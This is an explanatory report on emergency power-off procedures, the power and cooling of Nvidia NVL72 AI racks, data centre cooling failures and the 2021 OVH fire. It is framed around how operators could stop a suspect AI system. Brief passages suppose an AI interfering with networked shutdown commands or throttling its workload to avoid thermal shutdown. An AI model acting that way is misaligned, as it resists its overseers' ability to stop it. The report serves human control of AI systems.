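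The safeguard with the largest drawback is a maintenance bypass, which disables the button while people work nearby. The University of Washington's *Data Centers and Mission Critical Facilities Operations Procedures* (2005) requires one. A planner gives the workers step-by-step instructions, and they must notify computer operations before the EPO becomes inactive and again when it returns to service. In between, pressing the button does nothing. The notifications matter as much as the switch because, if somebody forgets to remove the bypass, the hall may have no working EPO even though the button looks normal.

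### Who may press the button

Procedures differ mainly over whether people should call for help first. At UC San Diego, anyone who sees a danger in the server room must first contact the staff along the hallway and, if none are available, should immediately press any EPO button. Reasons to press it include fire, smoke and water entering the room. Detectors for smoke, excessive heat, fire and water under the floor can also trigger the EPO without anyone's approval.

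The University of Colorado's *Data Center Colocation* sets much stricter rules for customers who keep machines in the university's data centre. In most emergencies they must leave, call 911 and not touch the EPO. They may use it only in a life-threatening electrical emergency, such as an electrocution or electrical fire. According to the rules, any other use would have a grave effect on the university.

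Operations staff have more freedom. The San Diego Supercomputer Center trains its round-the-clock operators in where the EPO is and how to use it, according to its *Colocation and NAP Service Terms* (2025). The centre describes the system as for life safety but reserves the right to use it at its own discretion. A data centre with similar wording in its contracts could better justify pressing the button in an unfamiliar emergency, including one caused by software.

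Fermilab's procedure shows when approval makes sense. If the cooling fails and the air entering the computers rises above 85 degrees Fahrenheit, staff consult experts, who may decide to shut down more systems or even use the EPO to protect the equipment. The procedure also calls for contacting the database expert as soon as possible, because databases may become corrupted if they lose power before being shut down properly. Staff usually have time to telephone someone when equipment overheats, but not when a person is being electrocuted. If staff suspected they had lost control of an AI system, the person beside the button probably couldn't judge the danger alone and would need to reach someone who understood the system.

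Many organisations base their rules on a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. Tarleton State University's *PE-10* (2024), its version of the emergency shutoff control, requires the organisation to keep the switch accessible to authorised staff and protect it from unauthorised use. George Mason University's *Data Center Physical, Environmental & Operational Controls Center Standard* (2025) gives that access to the university's facilities and operations staff. These rules specify who can reach the switch but leave the decision to press it to the organisation's own procedures.

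Customers may also have to bear the losses from an unauthorised press. A contract clause from the data centre company RagingWire, reproduced by Law Insider, excludes liability for outages caused by unauthorised use of an EPO or by legally required tests of it. Operators therefore have a financial reason to define who is authorised, and it is in staff members' own interest to find out before an emergency.

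Staff need training in shutdown and recovery as well as the location of the button. IBM's *Emergency planning for continuous operations* recommends teaching them to recognise the alarms and to shut off the electricity, the air conditioning and the chilled water that serves the computers. In New York, staff also needed practice in restoring power. Lieber said a lack of training or proper protocols was one way such a mistake can happen.

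In a fire, site staff have to work with the emergency services. The *Data Center Design Guideline* (2026), a consultation draft from the Australian fire service Fire Rescue Victoria, requires an emergency response plan before a data centre opens and provides for a company liaison officer to attend the site during an incident. The draft lists the dangers for firefighters, including batteries that keep a high voltage even when they seem discharged. Heat may also damage the controls so badly that nobody can isolate the power, in which case a fire crew can press the EPO and still face live equipment.

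## Switching off a liquid-cooled AI rack: Nvidia's NVL72

An NVL72 is a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs linked so closely that software can treat them as one very large GPU. The current version, the Vera Rubin NVL72, follows the GB200 and GB300 versions of the Blackwell generation. Nvidia says it is in full production, and Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, reported in July that CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle already had racks running. Most NVL72 racks in use are probably still Blackwell ones, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* put the new systems at only about a fifth of Nvidia's data centre revenue for that quarter.

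### What feeds the rack

GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes one manufacturer's version of the rack, which has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine switch trays that connect the GPUs to each other. Alternating current arrives through heavy flexible cables called whips. Four power shelves convert it to direct current at about 54 volts and feed a single busbar, which can carry 5,000 amps and supplies the trays.

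Published power figures differ because they measure different things. *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 Nvidia white paper by Huntington and Tu, gives 330 kilowatts (kW) as the most the power system can supply to a Vera Rubin rack. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kW per rack. Nearly all the electricity a rack uses turns into heat, so 227 kW is probably the better estimate of its draw at full load. Supermicro also allows 5 megawatts (MW) for a unit of 16 racks, or about 310 kW each, which presumably also covers networking, storage and other equipment. For the GB300 version, Lenovo gives a load of 118 kW cooled by liquid and 18 kW cooled by air.

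| | Blackwell NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and CPUs | 72 and 36 | 72 and 36 |
| Power shelves | 6 or 8, at 33 kW each in the GB200 | 4, at 110 kW each |
| Rating of each whip | 60 amps | 100 amps |
| Redundancy in Nvidia's design | 6 of 8 feeds are enough | 3 of 4 feeds are enough |
| Estimated full load | about 136 kW (GB300) | about 227 kW |
| Most the power system can supply | 145 kW | 330 kW |

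### Why opening one feed leaves the rack running

In the simplest redundant design, a rack has two feeds, A and B, and either can carry the full load. Each feed supplies half of the power shelves, and all the shelves connect to the same busbar. When someone opens the breaker on feed A, the shelves on that feed stop and the shelves on feed B supply more current. The trays still get power from the busbar, so their jobs keep running.

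Vera Rubin's four-feed design works the same way but needs three of the four feeds. If one feed is lost, the other three shelves can supply 330 kW. If two are lost, the remaining shelves can supply 220 kW, just short of the estimated full load. The shelves might then shut down from overload, or the rack might keep running because its chips were drawing slightly less than their maximum. A related rack for Nvidia's smaller Rubin systems has the same four shelves but a rated load of only 220 kW, according to Nvidia's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*, so it can lose two shelves and still run at full power.

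A lightly loaded rack can lose even more power shelves and stay on. In an example from a manual by Nvidia (2025), a GB200 rack with all 72 GPUs idle draws 28.5 kW through eight shelves, a load that one 33 kW shelf could in principle carry. Turning off a rack at the breakers therefore requires opening every breaker that feeds it.

A rack may have more input cords than the number of feeds suggests. Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) describes a shelf with two input cords, so a rack with four of these shelves would have eight. Flex also mentions a version with an automatic transfer switch, which could presumably switch the shelf to a second source when the first one fails.

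### From one tray to the whole hall

The narrowest method is to send a command to a tray's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that can turn off the tray's main processors without going through their operating system. Nvidia's *Rack Reboot Sequence* lists the command. An administrator can send it to one tray or, with a script, to thousands, but needs access to the management network and a valid login. The BMC itself stays on, so anyone else with that access can turn the tray back on.

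Each power shelf also has a controller with its own network port. Flex lists commands that turn off one power supply, turn off the whole shelf or restart the rack's power. Nvidia's procedure for a full restart is to turn off all the shelves in the rack, wait three to five minutes for the capacitors to discharge, and then check that none of the trays responds on the network. The shelf controller can draw power through its network cable, so it can keep working after the shelf is off. This helps with maintenance, but it also leaves a way to turn the rack back on remotely.

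Many ordinary racks contain a rack PDU, a strip of outlets that often has its own breakers. The NVL72 doesn't normally need one, because the whips go straight to the power shelves. HPE's *Power Off Compute Cabinets* describes how staff switch off the breakers by hand on HPE supercomputers. On some PDUs, they may need a flat-blade screwdriver. Standard racks typically have two redundant PDUs, so staff have to turn off both. In HPE's liquid-cooled cabinets, opening the breakers also turns off the cabinet controllers, but the 480-volt busbars stay live until someone disconnects the building's supply.

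The next place to cut power to an NVL72 is the plug-in box on the overhead busway. Someone on the floor may need a ladder or a pole to reach its breaker. If the breaker has a shunt trip or a motor, the building management system, which controls the hall's power and cooling equipment, can open it remotely.

Nvidia already specifies a remote shutdown of this kind for coolant leaks. Under its guidance for GB200 and GB300 racks (Nvidia), the company's cluster management software, Mission Control, immediately turns off the power shelves' output when it detects a rack-level leak and alerts the building management system. That system then opens all the breakers to the rack and closes the liquid valves in both directions. If the building's own sensors find the leak first, the building system opens the breakers without waiting for Mission Control. If a leak affects a whole row, the building system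 opens the breakers for every rack in the row and shuts down the row's coolant distribution unit.

Under the default thresholds in Nvidia's manual, if one or two devices leak, the software turns off only those devices. If three leak in the same rack, it turns off the whole rack and isolates it from power and coolant. If five leak in a row of racks, seven in a room or eleven in a building, it extends the power-off to that whole area, although these wider rules don't call for opening the breakers.

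An operator with Mission Control could adapt it to stop a building full of AI racks from a keyboard. But the software requires a licence, and large cloud companies may use their own tools. An intruder or an AI system could also interfere with the command, as with networked breakers. The building management system is a better route if it runs on a separate network. Nvidia recommends a firewall and encryption for the message server that links Mission Control to the building management system. By default, the two systems exchange a signal every five seconds to show that the connection works.

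Further upstream, one breaker can cut power to a whole row. Judging by Microsoft's power figures, a row at its Fairwater site near Atlanta has about ten Blackwell racks. If two busways supply the row, someone has to open the breakers for both. The UPS output breakers or a room-wide EPO can cut power to the entire hall.

| Method | Time for the chips to stop | Works remotely | Depends on a network | Racks affected |
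|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to a tray's BMC | seconds | yes | yes | part of one rack, or as many as a script covers |
| Power-shelf control | seconds | yes | yes | one for each set of shelves |
| Rack PDU, if there is one | under a second after the last breaker opens | on some models | only for remote use | one |
| Busway plug-in breakers | under a second after the last breaker opens | with a shunt trip or motor | not by hand or over a dedicated wire | one |
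| Row breakers | under a second after the last breaker opens | often | not by hand or over a dedicated wire | about ten |
| UPS output breakers or hall EPO | under a second after the last breaker opens | often | not by hand or over a dedicated wire | the whole hall |

The times are estimates and exclude getting permission or walking to the breaker. The last four assume that the rack has no battery downstream of the cut.

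### Energy left in the rack

The chips keep running briefly after the last breaker opens, because Flex's power supplies maintain full output for more than 20 milliseconds after their input fails. Each supply also stores more than 1,200 joules, which smooths the sudden power swings that AI training causes. Nvidia found that similar storage in the GB300's power supplies cut the peak power drawn from the grid by 30% during a training run.

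Four Vera Rubin shelves have 24 power supplies, which together store at least 28,800 joules. At 227 kW, that would last about an eighth of a second even if the rack could use all of it. The chips therefore can't keep computing during the three-to-five-minute wait in Nvidia's restart procedure, which lets the leftover charge drain. HPE says the warning lights on its machines' power supplies take about 30 seconds to go out.

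Batteries beside the racks make more difference. Huntington and Tu describe a separate power rack, due to enter production in the third quarter of 2026, that converts the building's alternating current to 800 volts of direct current for one or two neighbouring compute racks. One option includes four 20 kW battery units that together can supply 80 kW for 60 seconds. A fully loaded Vera Rubin rack would need about three such sets to run for a minute. If its chips slowed down and used a quarter of the power, those three sets might last about four minutes.

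These batteries are downstream of the busway breakers, so to stop the chips immediately, an operator would also have to turn off the batteries or cut the 800-volt cables between the two racks. Each cable has a short pin that cuts the power if the connection breaks. The pin is mainly there to keep anyone from pulling out a live plug, but it may also help in a shutdown.

### What 800-volt direct current changes

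Nvidia wants higher voltage because supplying more power to a rack at 54 volts takes a very large current, and so a lot of copper. The same power at 800 volts needs about a fifteenth of the current. The usual supply today is still 480-volt alternating current. Huntington and Tu expect the first direct-current busways for whole rows no earlier than the third quarter of 2027. Racks that take 800 volts directly, and may approach 1 MW each, would come later.

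Direct current is harder for a breaker to interrupt than alternating current. When a breaker's contacts separate, current can continue through the air between them as an arc. The arc can go out when alternating current falls to zero, which happens twice in every cycle, but direct current has no such pauses, so the breaker has to force it to stop. For the first 800-volt plug-in boxes, Huntington and Tu favour mechanical breakers, which may take up to about 20 milliseconds to clear a fault. Solid-state breakers, which use semiconductors to stop the current, can clear one in less than a millisecond.

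That difference hardly matters for shutting down an AI system, since either kind is far quicker than a person, but it matters much more for worker safety. An arc flash is a burst of intense heat and light from current passing through air, and it can badly burn anyone nearby. Its energy depends mainly on how much current flows and for how long. A faster breaker ends the arc sooner, and converters can limit the current that feeds it.

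Whether 800-volt halls will be safer than today's is uncertain. Huntington and Tu argue that power converters often deliver less current into a fault than the utility and rotating machines do on an alternating-current system. But Yang and Tu, engineers at Siemens and Nvidia, warn that capacitors throughout a direct-current network release their energy quickly in a fault and greatly increase the current. The white paper therefore calls for limits on the current from batteries and capacitors as well as from the main supply. Uptime Institute's *800V DC arc flash risks will depend on design* (2026) takes the position in its title, which seems right while much of the equipment is still in development.

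Electric shock is also a danger. Alternating current can make a person's muscles lock on to a conductor, while direct current more often causes a single contraction, but Huntington and Tu call for strict protection against both. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800 VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production*, an open specification that the industry published in July 2026 requires safeguards including continuous insulation monitoring, arc detection and connector interlocks.

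The planned interlock could also make a rack easier to turn off. Each cable from the busway will have a contactor, a heavy-duty switch that stays open unless it receives a signal from a properly locked connector. When a worker releases the connector, the contactor cuts the power before the plug comes free. A designer could run the signals for a whole hall through one hard-wired emergency switch, so that opening that switch would disconnect every rack. The white paper doesn't propose this use, though the planned design already includes the contactors it would need.

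Solid-state breakers stop the current without opening a physical gap, so a little can still leak through. Workers who need to be certain that the equipment is dead would normally want a mechanical disconnect as well, preferably one they can lock open.

### Opening the breakers for 1,000 racks

Suppose an operator has lost confidence in its networks and wants to cut power by hand to 1,000 Vera Rubin racks, which hold 72,000 GPUs. The calculation below rests on these assumptions:

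- each rack draws 227 kW, for a total of 227 MW
- each rack has two feeds with one breaker each
- ten people work in parallel and take 30 seconds per breaker, including the walk to the next one
- the site follows Argonne National Laboratory's layout, with four UPS modules for every 2.5 MW of computing and no spare blocks
- every UPS has an output breaker downstream of its bypasses, and the racks have no batteries
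- nobody makes a mistake or closes a breaker again

The crew has to open 2,000 rack breakers, which takes 1 hour and 40 minutes. If each rack has eight cords with separate breakers, the number rises to 8,000 and the job takes 6 hours and 40 minutes.

In Argonne's layout, 227 MW of computing needs 91 blocks spread across 16 halls. The same crew could cut off the computers in about 18 minutes by opening the 364 main breakers at the UPS outputs. Opening the 91 feeder breakers would take less than five minutes but would only shift the computers to backup power.

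| What the crew opens | Breakers | Time for ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Rack breakers, two per rack | 2,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Rack breakers, eight per rack | 8,000 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| UPS output breakers | 364 | about 18 minutes |
| Block feeder breakers | 91 | under 5 minutes, but backup power takes over |

The 30 seconds is a guess, and the results scale with it. A crew might take twice as long if it needed a ladder for every box, or if it padlocked each breaker to stop anyone closing it, as is common during maintenance. A working EPO in each hall would reduce the job to 16 buttons, which ten people already in the right places could press within minutes.

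If the crew has to work rack by rack, opening both breakers at each rack before moving on would turn off the first racks within a minute and half of all the racks in 50 minutes. Opening feed A on every rack before starting on feed B would take the same 50 minutes without stopping any GPUs.

Even then, a job might continue on the racks that still had power. A large training run usually stops when it loses some of its GPUs, but Mission Control can restart interrupted jobs automatically. The crew would do better to switch off the racks running the suspect system first, if they could identify them.

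Future racks could make the work quicker, because each breaker would control more computing. Nvidia is developing 1,250-amp breakers for its 800-volt racks, each enough for about 1 MW. The same 227 MW would need 227 racks, with 454 breakers if each rack has two feeds. Ten people could open them in about 23 minutes.

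## The cooling failure at Microsoft's Sydney data centre in 2023

At 6:41 p.m. on 30 August 2023, the grid voltage dipped at several Microsoft data centres in Sydney after lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles away. The computers kept running, but many of the chillers, which cool the water circulating through the buildings, shut down. Two data halls overheated, and about three hours later staff turned off the computers that were still running in them. According to Information Age, the outage affected customers of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, including the airline Jetstar, the accounting software company MYOB, ME Bank and Bank of Queensland.

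### Why the chillers stayed off

Microsoft published a preliminary review within days and a fuller one later. According to the fuller review, quoted by DatacenterDynamics, some chillers restarted by themselves but 13 needed a manual restart. The immediate reason, according to the preliminary review quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, was that the chillers had not sent their pumps the signal to run, and a chiller can't work without water flowing through it.

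The night team went from roof to roof restarting the chillers. By the time it reached the last five, which cooled the two halls that overheated, the water in their loop was too hot for them to start. A chiller locks out above a certain water temperature to avoid damage.

Those halls had seven chillers and needed at least four. When the voltage dipped, the five that were running stopped, and only one of the two on standby worked. Spare chillers protect well against a single breakdown, but a voltage dip can stop several chillers at once. The computers were better protected because they had UPS batteries, as did those at New York's subway control centre in 2021.

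John Booth, a data centre consultant, told DatacenterDynamics that the design was at fault and the dip should have started the backup generators. But a dip is usually over before a generator can start, so the chillers would probably have stopped anyway. A reliable automatic restart would have helped more, and Microsoft has since changed its chiller controls to provide one.

The times below come from DatacenterDynamics and from Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023), a summary for database administrators.

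| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the dip |
|---|---|---|
| 08:41 | Voltage dips | – |
| 10:30 | Monitoring detects storage and database failures | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 11:15 | Repeated attempts to restart the last five chillers have failed | 2 hours 34 minutes |
| 11:34 | Staff begin shutting down the two halls remotely | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| 12:12 | Chillers are running again | 3 hours 31 minutes |
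| 13:30 | Hall temperatures are back to normal | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 15:10 | All equipment has power again | 6 hours 29 minutes |
| 22:40 | Most services have recovered | about 14 hours |
| 20:00 on 3 September | Last services recover | about four and a half days |

Turning off the computers reduced the heat entering the water loop, so the water cooled enough for the chillers to start. They were running 38 minutes after the shutdown began.

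Microsoft's account of its staffing changed. In its preliminary review, the company said that three people were on site, called that insufficient for such a large campus and announced a temporary increase to seven. In its final review, it said that the three were only the people available to reset chillers, and that other staff were also there. It concluded that three would have been enough if they had started with the chillers carrying the most heat. That explanation is plausible, though it suits the company. The team restarted the other eight chillers by hand, so the last five might also have started if someone had reached them earlier.

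### What to switch off first

When cooling fails, turning off some computers leaves more of the remaining cooling for the others. Compute servers are usually the best to stop first, because they produce most of the heat and can often repeat lost work. Storage is better stopped last, since other services depend on it and an abrupt stop can damage data.

In Sydney, some machines shut themselves down before staff had decided whether to shut them down. Heat also damaged some storage hardware. Technicians had to remove and reseat components one at a time to find out which were preventing a machine from starting. They temporarily put some faulty parts back to recover the data. So many storage machines were off or damaged that some customers lost access to every copy of their data. During the recovery, a group of servers hosting more than 250,000 databases failed, and Microsoft had no well-tested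 tools for moving databases out of the group.

An AI company might find the choice easier during a training run, because GPUs use most of the power and the run can restart from its last saved state. If the company were trying to stop a suspect AI system, though, it would want to shut down the machines running that system first, even if others were hotter.

### The outage that halted CME trading

The computers also kept their power in November 2025, when a cooling failure at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading on markets run by CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. CME had sold the building to the data centre company CyrusOne in 2016 and leased space in it. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing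 weather. The cooling system became overloaded, and CME said the first attempts to fix it made the problem worse and caused several chillers to fail.

Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) reported in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* that the temperature inside passed 38 °C despite the cold outside. Trading stopped for about ten hours, affecting oil, gold and US Treasury futures around the world. CME had a backup site near New York but decided against moving there because it expected a short outage.

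The failure developed much more slowly than the one in Sydney. CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 a.m. Central time on 27 November, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME emailed its announcement of the halt more than 16 hours later. CME could make only limited use of that time because it controlled its computers and trading systems but depended on CyrusOne for information about the cooling. CyrusOne had in turn outsourced the running of its facilities to the property company JLL, according to Carrier Management (2025).

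Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* classifies the outage as a mechanical and thermal single-point failure. As in Sydney, having several chillers didn't help much, because one mistake affected the system they shared.

### How hot the halls get

Two failures in the summer of 2026 show more clearly how fast a hall heats up. On 15 July, a three-millisecond voltage drop hit a data centre in the Netherlands that another company ran for Google. Computers can keep running through a drop that short, but it disabled a chiller controller. According to Google Cloud's incident report (2026), the chillers still had power but their pumps didn't restart, much as in Sydney. The backup cooling was unavailable because of construction work.

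Network switches passed 60 °C within 41 minutes. Six storage clusters shut themselves down after 68 minutes, and the hall reached 44 °C after about two hours. Google began turning off servers half an hour later, starting with reserve machines in one of the affected services. It could shut down only the devices still reachable over the network. An operator that plans to stop an overheating hall remotely therefore has to act before the switches fail. Staff at the site eventually restored the water flow by changing the pumps from automatic to manual control.

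The other case involved GPU halls at a data centre that the AI cloud company Nebius used in the United States. On 19 August, a storm disabled the chilled-water loop and the building management system. Because the management system was down, neither Nebius nor the company running the building received an alarm. According to Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis*, the first GPU overheating alerts came about 70 minutes after the cooling stopped. The power systems in many racks tripped after a little over two hours, when the air entering the machines reached as much as 58.5 °C.

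By the time Nebius considered an orderly shutdown, about a quarter of the affected servers had already shut down automatically. Staff took 19 minutes to contact the building's operator. Despite the heat, only about a third of the running virtual machines (software computers that share physical servers) stopped. For about two hours, none of the region's virtual machines could connect to outside networks, though some could still communicate with each other.

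Heat can therefore shut down power equipment as well as chips. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, also reported that servers lost power during a cooling failure in Northern Virginia, according to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*.

### Why a liquid-cooled rack heats up faster

An air-cooled hall takes an hour or more to overheat, partly because its air, metal, concrete and chilled water absorb so much heat. In a liquid-cooled AI rack, a coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps a much smaller amount of liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. If the CDU can no longer pass the heat to the building's water, the liquid warms quickly.

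The rate is the heating power divided by the mass of the liquid and its specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by 1 °C. For water, that is about 4,186 joules. If a rack puts 120 kilowatts (kW) into 50 kg of water, the calculation is:

120,000 ÷ (50 × 4,186) ≈ 0.57 °C per second

The water would be 20 °C hotter after about 35 seconds.

The 120 kW is close to the actual power of current racks. *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (2026) gives 1,200 watts for each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 and 300 watts for each CPU, which comes to about 97 kW for a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. For the GB300 and Vera Rubin racks, the table below uses cooling figures from Lenovo and Supermicro. The 50 kg is only an assumption, since the amount of coolant depends on the pipes and on how many racks share a CDU. The table shows how long a 20 °C rise takes with less coolant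 per rack and with more.

| Rack | Heat | 25 kg of water | 50 kg | 100 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 97 kW | 22 seconds | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| GB300 | 118 kW | 18 seconds | 35 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Vera Rubin | 227 kW | 9 seconds | 18 seconds | 37 seconds |

These times hold only if the pumps still circulate the water, the chips stay at full power and none of the heat goes into the pipes or other metal. Real racks would probably take somewhat longer.

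If the pumps stop as well, each chip mainly heats the metal plate on top of it and the liquid trapped in that plate. Suppose a 1,200-watt GPU has a half-kilogram copper plate holding 50 grams of water. The plate and water would warm by about 3 °C per second, or 30 °C in ten seconds.

The chips are always hotter than the coolant. *A GPU Spatial Processing System for CHIME* (2020), which describes a computer for a Canadian radio telescope, reports GPUs running about 9 to 19 °C above their coolant. The coolant passed through four GPUs in turn, and the last was the hottest. While the pumps are running, a 20 °C rise in coolant temperature should make the chips about 20 °C hotter. The gap between chip and coolant temperatures may differ for Nvidia's current GPUs, which are much more powerful.

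### Throttling and automatic shutdown

A chip that gets too hot first slows itself down, or throttles, to produce less heat. *Design of an energy aware petaflops class high performance cluster* (2023) describes CPUs, GPUs and memory all throttling when they reach a maximum operating temperature. Throttling lets a job continue at a lower speed. If a 120 kW rack cut its power to a quarter, its 50 kg of water would take about 2 minutes 20 seconds to warm by 20 °C. With even partial cooling, the rack might run indefinitely at a lower speed.

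If throttling isn't enough, the chip turns itself off. *Cobalt* (2018), an account of a computer for the LOFAR radio telescope, describes this happening to Nvidia GPUs in a server with poor airflow. The GPUs reached about 70 °C while idle. Under load, they overheated and switched off before the engineers could get any useful test results. The engineers solved the problem by directing air through the GPUs, at first with cardboard and duct tape.

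Nvidia and its suppliers don't appear to have published a test that stops the coolant flow to a fully loaded AI rack, which would show how quickly its chips react. The closest evidence is an accident at Pawsey, an Australian supercomputing centre, in September 2025. Pawsey's *Cooling Unit (CDU) 1 has failed in Setonix* (2025) reports that the failure of one CDU took three racks offline, and with them about half of the GPU capacity of its Setonix supercomputer. All but one of the affected computers passed their tests after the racks restarted. The CDU failed again the next morning, and the manufacturer, HPE, found that its expansion tank had no pressure. The notice gives no temperatures or shutdown times, so it can't confirm the estimates above.

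Pumps use far less electricity than the chips they cool, so an operator can reasonably put them on a UPS, but this helps only if their controls also stay on. After the failure in the Netherlands, the company running the building added a portable UPS for the chiller controllers. Equipment on separate UPSs can also stop at the same time. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, three sets of chillers and pumps each had a different UPS, yet all of them stopped when one UPS failed on 29 August 2025. The laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025) lists the reason as unknown four days later.

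### Stopping the cooling on purpose

Someone who couldn't cut power to the computers might try to stop them by turning off the cooling. Seven chillers served the two halls in Sydney, so turning them off would take fewer actions than opening every rack breaker. Cooling equipment is often on a roof or in a separate plant room, so staff might be able to reach it without entering the hall. Even with backup batteries and generators, the computers wouldn't run for long without cooling.

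But the method is slow in an air-cooled hall. The halls in Sydney and the Netherlands ran for more than two and a half hours before staff turned off the remaining machines, and many of Nebius' virtual machines never stopped. Opening the last breaker to a rack, by contrast, takes effect in under a second. In a liquid-cooled hall, turning off the CDU pumps might stop the chips within a minute, but turning off only the chillers would take longer because the building's water has to warm up first.

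Turning off the cooling also leaves the shutdown to protections inside the equipment. The person doing it can't choose which machines stop first, and some may only slow down. An AI system that could control its own workload might reduce it enough to stay below the shutdown temperature, especially if some cooling remained. In the Nebius incident, heat disabled network equipment and parts of the system that managed the region while other servers kept running. That would make it harder for the operator to see what was still on.

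Some cooling systems are also designed to resist this kind of failure. The cooling at AWS's data centres in Tokyo was meant to go to maximum if its control system failed, according to The Stack, so disabling the controls of such a system could make the hall colder. During an earlier outage there, however, the cooling in one building shut down, and an emergency mode for blowing out hot air also failed. Servers powered off as the temperature rose.

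The strongest reason to use the breakers rather than stop the cooling is that heat can damage equipment. Chips usually protect themselves, but heat ruined storage parts in Sydney, and Nebius needed several days to repair some of its machines. Staff might also have to work in air hotter than 50 °C. A landlord that deliberately stopped the cooling could also face a contract dispute, because some leases let tenants leave over cooling failures, according to a Citigroup report cited by Energy Connects. Stopping the cooling therefore makes sense only if nobody can reach or trust the breakers.

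### When the cooling loses power first

An operator who cuts the grid supply could also stop the cooling without meaning to. The chillers usually have to wait for generators and then restart, while the computers keep running on UPS batteries. If someone has blocked the generators too, the computers might run without chillers for the five to fifteen minutes that the batteries last.

If cooling fails and the pumps have no backup power, a liquid-cooled rack may throttle or shut down within a minute. If the pumps keep running, the building's water can absorb heat for a while. For example, 2.5 megawatts of computing would warm 10 tonnes of water by 20 °C in about five and a half minutes. The hall could therefore overheat before its batteries run out.

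Cutting power to the racks first avoids this, because the chips stop producing heat almost immediately and the pumps can carry away what remains. An emergency switch that stops the computers and cooling together is also fairly safe for the chips, and US fire rules allow one button to do both. It is dangerous to cut the building's supply while the racks still have another source of power.

An outage at CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, suggests that liquid-cooled racks can need extra work after such an event. On 22 October 2026, one of its US sites lost both grid feeds and switched to generators, but its cooling was also disrupted. Pingoru's *CoreWeave Outage History* (2026), which copies the company's status notices, records an emergency power-off on some racks. CoreWeave restarted the air-cooled machines before the liquid-cooled ones. Some racks had cooling-related hardware problems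 and needed their coolant serviced before restarting. The site lost grid power and cooling again two days later, and CoreWeave didn't close the incident until 3 November.

The cooling at the same site failed again on 20 November. This time CoreWeave turned off some of the computers to reduce the heat while it worked with the building's operator to restore cooling, according to outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026).

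## Cutting all power during a fire: Strasbourg in 2021 and the UAE in 2026

At 00:35 on 10 March 2021, a fire alarm sounded at a Strasbourg data centre owned by the French cloud company OVH, now OVHcloud. Firefighters couldn't safely use large amounts of water until the power was off. The grid supply stayed on for 51 minutes after they asked for it to be cut, and some current remained on the site for another hour and 38 minutes. In March 2026, drones hit Amazon's AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). At one data centre, the fire department shut off both the supply and the generators, and AWS then needed permission to turn the power back on.

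Both companies mainly sold general cloud services from these sites, but cutting all power to an AI site with its own generators and batteries would involve the same steps.

### The night in Strasbourg

According to BEA-RI, the French industrial accident investigators, OVH had four working buildings on the site, SBG1 to SBG4, and a fifth under construction. The fire began in SBG2, which had six levels, a steel frame and wooden floors. Outside air flowed through the building to cool the servers, which saved energy but let smoke reach every floor within 15 minutes. Two 20-kilovolt grid lines powered the site, with diesel generators and rooms of lead-acid batteries as backup.

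Two fires started at almost the same time, one in a UPS and the other among its batteries in a separate room. Investigators could not establish why. Engineers had worked on the UPS in the days before the fire because it kept switching to bypass for no known reason. Sensors recorded unusual humidity near it at about 23:15 and again just after 00:30, which could mean a leak or a measurement error.

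A guard and two technicians were on duty. The guard reached the power room two minutes after the alarm and found thick black smoke. Everyone was out of the building two minutes later. The table gives BEA-RI's times and the intervals calculated from them.

| Time | Event | Since the alarm | Since the request to cut power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:35 | Alarm sounds | – | – |
| 00:42 | OVH calls the fire service | 7 minutes | – |
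| 00:52 | Fire service alerts the electricity utility | 17 minutes | – |
| 00:59 | Firefighters arrive and ask for a power cut | 24 minutes | – |
| 01:13 | OVH cuts backup power to SBG2 | 38 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 01:27 | Utility's crew arrives | 52 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 01:28 | OVH cuts backup power to SBG1, SBG3 and SBG4 | 53 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 01:50 | Utility cuts the grid supply remotely | 1 hour 15 minutes | 51 minutes |
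| 02:14 | Current is still present in SBG2 | 1 hour 39 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 03:28 | No current remains on the site | 2 hours 53 minutes | 2 hours 29 minutes |
| 06:45 | Fire is under control | 6 hours 10 minutes | 5 hours 46 minutes |
| 10:02 | Fire is out | 9 hours 27 minutes | 9 hours 3 minutes |

When the firefighters arrived, they saw electric arcs in the power room, so they laid out a hose and waited for the power to be cut. They had begun spraying the front of SBG2 by 01:28, but by about 02:00 the whole building was alight. BEA-RI estimates that the site was electrically safe from about 02:30, when the firefighters began using water on a large scale. That is almost an hour before the 03:28 in its account of the fire service's operation, and the report doesn't explain the difference.

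Other accounts give different times for the power cut. The trade publication DCD (DatacenterDynamics) says the utility cut the power at 01:30, but the BEA-RI report it was summarising gives 01:50. According to Donelan (2022), in *OVH data center fire (2021) report*, the fire service reported that the utility's crew arrived at 01:20 and the supply went off only at 03:28, with current still in the inverters. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* says cutting the power took two hours.

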